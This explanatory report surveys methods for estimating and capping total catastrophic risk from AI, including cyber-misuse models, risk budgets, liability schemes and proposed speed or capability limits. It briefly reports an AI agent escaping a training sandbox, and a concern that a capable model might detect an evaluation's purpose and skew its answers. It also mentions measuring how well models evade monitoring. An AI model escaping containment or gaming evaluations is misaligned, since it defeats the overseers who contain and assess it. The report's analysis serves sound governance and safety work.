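The analysts calculate an attack's chance of success from the chance of success at each step. If a group has a 20 percent chance of getting into a company's network, and then chances of 50, 40 and 50 percent at the next three steps, the whole attack has a 2 percent chance of success. The analysts link these steps in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it.

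The network represents AI capability using *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to succeed at a particular step, assuming a given task is the hardest the model can solve. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two extremes. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the damage each time, producing a spread of possible totals.

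Murray and colleagues also tested whether their reviewers were paying attention. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was checking, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that the expert was checking carefully, but it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

### The cyber results

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, covering threats from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws.

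In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no useful AI. The expected damage from amateur phishing rose by the largest proportion. An AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks would raise the estimates further. Depending on the scenario, AI increased the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate or the damage they did, so the models contained no single weak point to defend.

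Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied for estimates on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity experts.

Where the two could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences also multiplied together, so the humans expected a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

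Each result came with a range covering the middle half of the simulated values. For the human experts, a few enormous values pulled the average above the top of that range, so more than three-quarters of the values were below average. In almost every scenario, the uncertainty grew as the AI became more capable. The ranges also reflect only the uncertainty that the experts recognized. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

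In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues suspected that the average also fell because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which left out rare but very costly outcomes. A decision-maker who took the fall at face value would think AI had made the world safer, when part of the change may reflect how the estimators described their uncertainty.

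The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The expected losses from the nine scenarios can be added if the scenarios do not overlap, even if the attacks are related. But the sum leaves out every attack that nobody modeled, so it is not a total for cybercrime. A kind of attack that never happens without AI is especially hard to include, because it has no past rate to use as a baseline. The models also leave out any new defenses that companies might adopt in response.

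### Spending a risk budget

Campos and colleagues propose connecting such estimates to a limit by treating a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different capabilities. A company that wants a model to be good at programming might allot a large share to cyberattacks, leaving less for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the yearly budget is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, the company could allow 0.6 percent for cyberattacks, 0.3 percent for biological weapons and 0.1 percent for everything else. By the union bound, the total chance would be at most 1 percent, regardless of how the risks were related.

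The company then translates each share into test results. In Campos and colleagues' fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench requires a certain level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. Any two of the risk limit, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. If the company cannot make its safeguards strong enough, it must pause development.

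The budget renews every year, so a company that used the full 1 percent each year would have a 39 percent chance of at least one such loss within 50 years. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk society accepts from AI systems, but they describe individual developers using it. If five developers each used the full 1 percent, their combined risk could be 4.9 percent a year.

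The suggested risk register could also hide a company's total risk. It would have an entry for each kind of risk, showing the level for the company's riskiest model. If ten models each carried an independent 0.5 percent risk, the register would show 0.5 percent, although their combined risk would be 4.9 percent.

The SaferAI cyber models estimate average damage, which is hard to compare with a limit of this kind. An average loss of $5 million a year could come from losing $5 million every year or from a 1 percent chance each year of losing $500 million. To check whether losses stay within the limit, analysts would have to model the rare, very large ones separately, as Murray and colleagues suggest for future work.

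Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose continually updating the risk estimate while an AI system runs. Their program monitors the system's inputs and outputs, predicts what should happen next, and treats surprising behavior as possible evidence of danger. It divides the risk among the system's data, hardware and model, each with its own limit. If one part seems to exceed its limit, the program can restrict that part.

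In their invented example, an assistant for clinicians gets a question about taking two medicines together and answers that no special monitoring is necessary. CENTRY had calculated that an answer this confident, with no source, would occur only 4 percent of the time. It does not determine whether the answer is medically correct. It would estimate which part of the system was probably responsible and could, for instance, cut off a doubtful data source.

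CENTRY's "budget" limits the risk at each moment and does not keep a running total of risk already taken. It aims for a high probability of staying within the limits over a fixed number of future steps. A breach does not necessarily cause harm, but at least one breach becomes more likely the longer the system runs.

Banerjee and Raju prove many theorems about when the method would work, assuming, for example, that the program's ratings rarely miss a real danger and that its interventions actually reduce the risk. The paper proposes experiments to test whether any real AI system meets these conditions. SaferAI's method has at least produced estimates from human experts about real kinds of attack, although nobody has checked its forecasts against later losses.

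### Are the estimates too uncertain to add up?

Uncertainty is a problem for every numerical limit on AI risk, whether the limit applies to a single model or to the total. Skeptics can reasonably object that nobody knows the chance of an event that has never happened, and that adding several guesses produces only another guess. But a developer who cannot estimate the total risk also cannot show that the next release is acceptably safe.

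Adding uncertain risk estimates can still give a useful total. If one risk lies between 0.001 and 1 percent and another between 0.01 and 0.02 percent, the total is at most 1.02 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first risk, so studying that one would do the most to improve the estimate.

Analysts can bound the total risk by adding up upper bounds on the separate threats, but defensible bounds on unprecedented events tend to be high. Thirty releases without such an event, for example, rule out only risks above about 10 percent per release. Caution also compounds, so analysts who double the probability of each step in a five-step attack inflate their final figure 32-fold.

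The bounds also cover only the threats on the list. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Participants suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the total, because they model only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Developers could therefore be exceeding a limit even when the estimate falls below it, although a lower bound above the limit would show that they had broken it.

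Another reply is to limit what models can do, since engineers can test a model's capabilities before release more easily than its risks. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards once a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

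However, setting a capability threshold still requires an uncertain estimate of how much risk goes with each ability. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people use a model or how many models there are. A model with 100 million users is more dangerous than one with the same test score and 1,000 users, and twenty models just below the threshold can together carry more risk than one model above it.

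Engineers often handle uncertainty by adding a safety margin. If the limit is 1 percent and estimates could be too low by a factor of ten, a regulator can require an estimate of at most 0.1 percent. This works only if the regulator knows roughly how wrong the estimates could be. The highest of Anthropic's overall estimates for a new biological weapon was 400 times the lowest, so a tenfold margin on the lowest would have been far too small. A strict margin also gives companies more reason to produce low estimates, a danger that Koessler and colleagues see in any risk threshold.

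### What practitioners still dispute

Many current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. An attack that needs five steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would succeed once in 100,000 attempts if the steps were independent, but once in ten if a single underlying ability decided all five. SaferAI's network accounts for some of this dependence by linking the steps to the same benchmarks. Modeling every connection would be laborious, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs, and the strength of each link would be another guess.

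For the same reason, participants doubted that more detailed models are better. A long chain of calculations can give a false sense of accuracy when most of the numbers come from judgment. Many favored running several simpler models and comparing the results. Two models might give damage estimates that differ tenfold and still show that the same precaution would prevent the most damage. That is enough to choose between precautions, but a limit on total risk depends on the size of the risk, and the models' estimates of that differ.

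They also disagreed about who should make the estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Good general forecasters might help, but it is unclear whether they can judge such technical questions. Experts simulated by AI are cheap and fast, and some participants wanted to test them further. Others distrusted using AI to judge the dangers of AI, particularly because a more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and skew its answers.

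Nobody had a full solution for checking the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Researchers can still test parts of such a model. If it assumes that AI doubles a novice hacker's chance of breaking into a network, they can check that figure by running a trial with and without AI, although the result may soon be out of date. Most participants therefore wanted analysts to revise their estimates whenever important new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

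## How could a limit on total AI risk be divided and enforced?

Suppose governments decide that AI may carry at most a 1 percent chance of a global catastrophe over the next ten years. If five developers each release four models a year, 200 releases have to share that 1 percent. An equal share is 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000, per release. If the number of developers doubles, each share falls to 1 in 40,000, even though no model has become more dangerous.

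No developer could show from experience that it meets such a limit. It would take 60,000 releases without a catastrophe to rule out a risk above 1 in 20,000, by the rule of three. But the example is still useful for comparing ways to divide a total.

### Four ways to divide the budget

With equal shares, each of the five developers may run a 0.2 percent risk over the decade. If a sixth arrives halfway through, when the others have used half of the budget, all six must share the remaining 0.5 percent, and each of the original five gets 0.083 percent for the last five years instead of 0.1 percent. They therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out, and any of them could try to get a second share by spinning off a subsidiary.

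Regulators could instead give priority to the models with the highest expected benefit per unit of risk. Suppose 0.03 percent of the budget is left. One model worth $150 billion would use all of it, while three models worth $100 billion each would use 0.01 percent apiece. The three would provide twice the benefit for the same risk. But somebody has to forecast these benefits, and every applicant has a reason to exaggerate them.

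A market would leave more of that judgment to the companies. Carbon trading schemes cap total emissions and let companies buy and sell the right to emit. A 2016 proposal for "risk contracts" applied the same idea to the risk of ending the world. Anyone could run a dangerous experiment after buying enough of a fixed risk budget. For example, each person alive would start with the right to impose a 1 in 10^15 risk, or about 7 in a million for all of humanity. In one way, trading suits global catastrophic risk better than ordinary pollution, because everyone is exposed to a global catastrophe whichever company holds the permit, while pollution can build up in one town.

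AI risk is much harder to measure than carbon emissions. Inspectors can calculate a power plant's emissions from the fuel it burns, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The 2016 proposal would charge for an upper bound on the risk. It would also make sellers give up some of their risk budget to cover the chance that a buyer breaks the rules, and this amount can exceed the risk the permit allows. Suppose a developer sells a permit for a 1 in 20,000 risk to a company that has a 1 percent chance of ignoring its limits and running a 2 percent risk. The chance of cheating adds 1 in 5,000 to the total risk, four times what the permit allows.

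Allocating the risk budget first come, first served requires no forecasts of benefit and no trading. But if ten developers each make four releases a year, and each release carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, the budget runs out after five years. Developers would all hurry to release models before then, and none of the budget would be left for a much safer model finished in the sixth year.

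| Rule | Newcomers | Models used only inside a company | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Get a share, which shrinks everyone else's | Compete with the company's releases for its share | May need several releases' worth of risk |
| Expected benefit | Must prove their worth without a record | Hard to value, since the public benefits only later | May earn a large share because anyone can use them |
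| Tradable permits | Must buy from rivals or at auction | Need permits before they earn any revenue | Need permits for all later years at once |
| First come, first served | Get whatever is left | Can use up the budget before the public sees a model | Can use up much of the budget in one step |

These rules would all miss risks from unreleased models if regulators counted only public releases. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain it. A company could also keep its strongest model in-house and use it to build the next one.

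The 2016 proposal describes a chain in which each AI system builds its successor. If the total risk budget is 1 percent and each system may use half of what remains, the first gets 0.5 percent, the second 0.25 percent and so on, so the total never exceeds 1 percent. But each system needs more safety work than the one before. If each would carry a 1 percent risk without safety work, and each unit of work halves that risk, the first system needs one unit and the tenth needs ten. Ten systems need 55 units altogether, and twenty need 210.

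Developers cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the risk from those models continues. Suppose a model adds 1 in 40,000 to the risk each year. If the developer keeps it closed and withdraws it after two years, it uses 1 in 20,000, which is one release's share. If the developer publishes the weights at the start of the decade, the model uses five shares. Publishing them in the tenth year would seem to use only half a share, because nearly all the risk falls after the budget ends. Regulators would have to count that later risk before publication, while they can still refuse to allow the release.

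### When developers' risks overlap

A limit on total risk is easiest to divide when each developer could cause a catastrophe only in its own way. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) models a game in which two players each decide whether to start *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Their risks add up in one version of the game, but in another, which rests on an extreme assumption, the danger is no greater if both players start than if only one does.

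Suppose two developers would each pose a 1 percent risk of catastrophe alone. Their combined risk is 1.99 percent if the risks are independent, but only 1 percent if both depend on the same unknown fact about the technology. In the second case, adding their individual risks would count 2 percent toward the limit, though the total risk is only 1 percent. Counting only the risk each developer adds assigns the full 1 percent to the first and nothing to the second. Splitting the risk evenly assigns 0.5 percent to each, but a developer's share then depends on how many others take the same risk, falling to 0.33 percent if a third joins.

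The *Shapley value* is a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint total. Each participant's share is the average amount they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. In the earlier example of three developers with a total risk of 89.3 percent, each could truthfully claim to add only 2.9 points. The Shapley value assigns each of them 29.8 points, so the shares add up to the total. But the calculation requires a risk estimate for every possible combination of developers, which means 1,023 estimates for ten developers.

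A simpler solution is to count each developer's full risk against the limit, even though this may overstate the total. By the union bound, the sum won't understate the total unless the models are more dangerous in combination, for example because a terrorist can use one to design a virus and another to get it manufactured.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who want to stay within their shares can misjudge a risk. Suppose a step would be disastrous, and each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and taking it. At least one developer is more likely to make this mistake as the number deciding for themselves grows. This problem is called the *unilateralist's curse*. When any developer can act alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for everyone.

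| Developers deciding independently | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Error rate each would need to keep that chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.10% |

A joint decision helps a great deal. If five developers vote and follow the majority, at least three have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is only 0.12 percent. Giving each developer a veto would be safer still but would also block many good projects. If the step were safe and each developer had a 5 percent chance of wrongly fearing it, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one would veto it. No voting rule helps if all five rely on the same flawed test.

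Independent action also has an advantage, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes as the flipside of the curse. If one state learns how to make advanced AI do what people intend and shares the method, others will probably adopt it.

Competition can push developers to proceed even when they judge the danger correctly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy first and identifies a "suicide region", where rational competitors deploy a technology even though its expected value is negative. In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger.

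*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers more hope that self-interest could lead states to pause. In its model, catastrophe has a 15 percent chance, and states can consider it worse than losing to a rival. Two such states can prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses.

Fear that a rival will race matters because it can weaken the case for holding back. Suppose one state is certain to race, which creates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A second state that joins in raises the chance to 28 percent if the two risks are independent. If the risks have the same cause, the chance stays at 15 percent, so the second state protects nobody by holding back. Both states could avoid this risk if each would stop once it could confirm that the other had stopped.

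### Making rivals pay

A limit caps total risk only if it stops developers from taking further risky steps once they have used up the risk budget. Most current proposals don't do this, and liability is the clearest example.

Courts can order a company to pay for the harm it causes, but no AI company could pay for a true catastrophe. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). If a release has a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing that much damage, the expected damage is $800 million. A company that can pay at most $200 billion faces an expected liability of only $10 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that to prevent the harm.

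Friedman proposes that the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. If they could raise another $1.8 trillion, the industry's expected liability for this release would be $100 million. Each company would then lose money if a rival caused a disaster. Friedman expects this to encourage companies to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share safety tools.

Each company's contribution would depend on how risky it is. A formula could estimate this from inputs such as the company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These inputs measure a company's size better than how careful it is, so if the formula used nothing else, a company that doubled its safety work but stayed the same size would owe as much as before.

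Companies might also take more risks if they expected rivals to cover part of the cost. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But bankruptcy could be harmful if that company was close to a safety breakthrough, or if less careful owners would acquire its technology. So Friedman also considers having rivals pay earlier, perhaps through loans that the company must repay.

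Liability puts a price on risk but doesn't limit it. Developers could keep releasing models as long as the profits seemed worth the price, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would pay anything. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei supports liability "based on fault". That is hard to reconcile with making careful companies pay for careless ones. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think AI also needs regulation.

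### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's outline for legislation, published on November 30, 2026, has five parts. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model. The government can block its release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
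3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second part would close the gap for models that never leave the company. But officials would judge one model at a time, so all 200 models in the example could pass even if their combined risk was far too high. The fifth part applies to the whole industry, but it limits the pace rather than the total risk.

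The speed limit could be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between when a company trains a much more capable model and when it uses that model to develop later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

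Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In this model, neither wait adds nearly that much time. Häggström assumed that about six generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, so even a full 14-day delay for each would add only 84 days. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, which delays that one model by more than the waiting period would.

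In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require slowing AI development for many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He would slow American companies while using export controls and better security to hold China back.

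Any such law also has to get past Congress and the president. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that developers should limit how far AI surpasses people. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

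Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

An agreed limit would stop the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone how much risk to take, which companies' separate safety frameworks cannot do. But a limit that keeps being raised does not cap the total risk, because any decision to raise it could be a fatal mistake.

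OpenAI suggested *perplexity* as the common measure, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The logarithm of perplexity is the *pretraining loss*, and lower values of either mean better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models better.

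Comparing companies on this measure takes some care because their models divide text differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140. Their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so a limit of 0.6 per token would stop the second model but not the first. Measuring the loss per character on the same text would avoid this.

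Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that, by Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

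Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would help, though less than other ways to slow AI down.

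The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they could also use the time to find better training methods. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that capabilities still improved about half as fast among open-weight models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

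Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would make the limit harder to get around, but regulators would still have to work out how much risk each score represents and how many models could be allowed at that score.

### Powers to stop a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate individual general-purpose models, require companies to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. For a company with a worldwide yearly turnover of €60 billion, the maximum fine is usually 3 percent of that turnover, or €1.8 billion. If the company expected to earn €5 billion from a forbidden release, the fine alone would not deter it, so the power to remove the model matters more. But a recall does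 little once people have downloaded the weights, and the Commission has no fixed limit on the models' combined risk.

A treaty that stopped the most dangerous work everywhere would come closest to limiting the total risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The halt would last until development could continue without the risks it is meant to prevent, including human extinction.

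Such a treaty limits the number of dangerous steps instead of giving each one a small allowance. The remaining risk then depends largely on cheating, which is why Scher and colleagues make verification central to the agreement. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a secret project escapes detection, and half of such projects end in catastrophe. The total risk over ten years is then 4.9 percent, almost five times the 1 percent budget in the example. To stay within that budget, inspectors would have to cut the yearly chance of an undetected project to about 0.2 percent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

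### Side effects of a limit

Established companies could use a limit to keep out competitors, especially if regulators based shares on past releases. Regulators can reduce this advantage by auctioning some of the budget or reserving part of it for newcomers, as COSPAR did when it set aside 12 percent of the Mars budget for smaller countries. Some restriction on entry also has a safety benefit, although it gives a few companies more power. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of going ahead by mistake, a group of twenty is almost three times as likely as a group of five to include at least one that does.

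A strict limit could also drive work to places that don't apply it. Suppose 20 of the 200 releases move to a country without rules, where each carries a 1 in 1,000 risk. The remaining 180 carry a combined risk of 0.9 percent, but the 20 that moved add 2 percent, raising the total to about 2.9 percent. Amodei wants to make such moves harder by blocking China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centers, and by protecting model weights from theft. These measures would not stop a country that can already train powerful models on its own, so its government would have to join the agreement.

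Companies that want more releases have a reason to report low risks. Honest errors can also cause trouble, because a fixed risk budget allows the most releases to the developer with the lowest estimates. Suppose two companies have models with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 per release, but one estimates 1 in 5,000 and the other 1 in 20,000. If each is allowed a total risk of 0.2 percent, the first may make 10 releases and the second 40. The second company's releases would then carry a true risk of about 0.4 percent, twice its limit. Regulators could assume a deliberately high risk for every model and lower it only after outside evaluators had checked the evidence. Companies would then benefit from investigating their risks, although they would still have a reason to present the results favorably.

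The hardest objection to answer about a limit on AI risk is that AI may reduce other dangers. Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Suppose a new model would add 0.3 percentage points to the risk from AI over a decade but cut the risk from pandemics by 0.5 points. A limit that counted only AI risk could block the model, leaving people in more danger overall.

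Regulators could give credit for such reductions, but only if they demanded the same quality of evidence for the benefits as for the risks. Otherwise a company could justify almost any danger by promising to reduce another one. Delaying a model also loses less protection than never releasing it. If the model would reduce pandemic risk by 0.05 points a year, a two-year delay loses 0.1 points of protection. The delay is worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the model's own risk from 0.3 to below 0.2 points.
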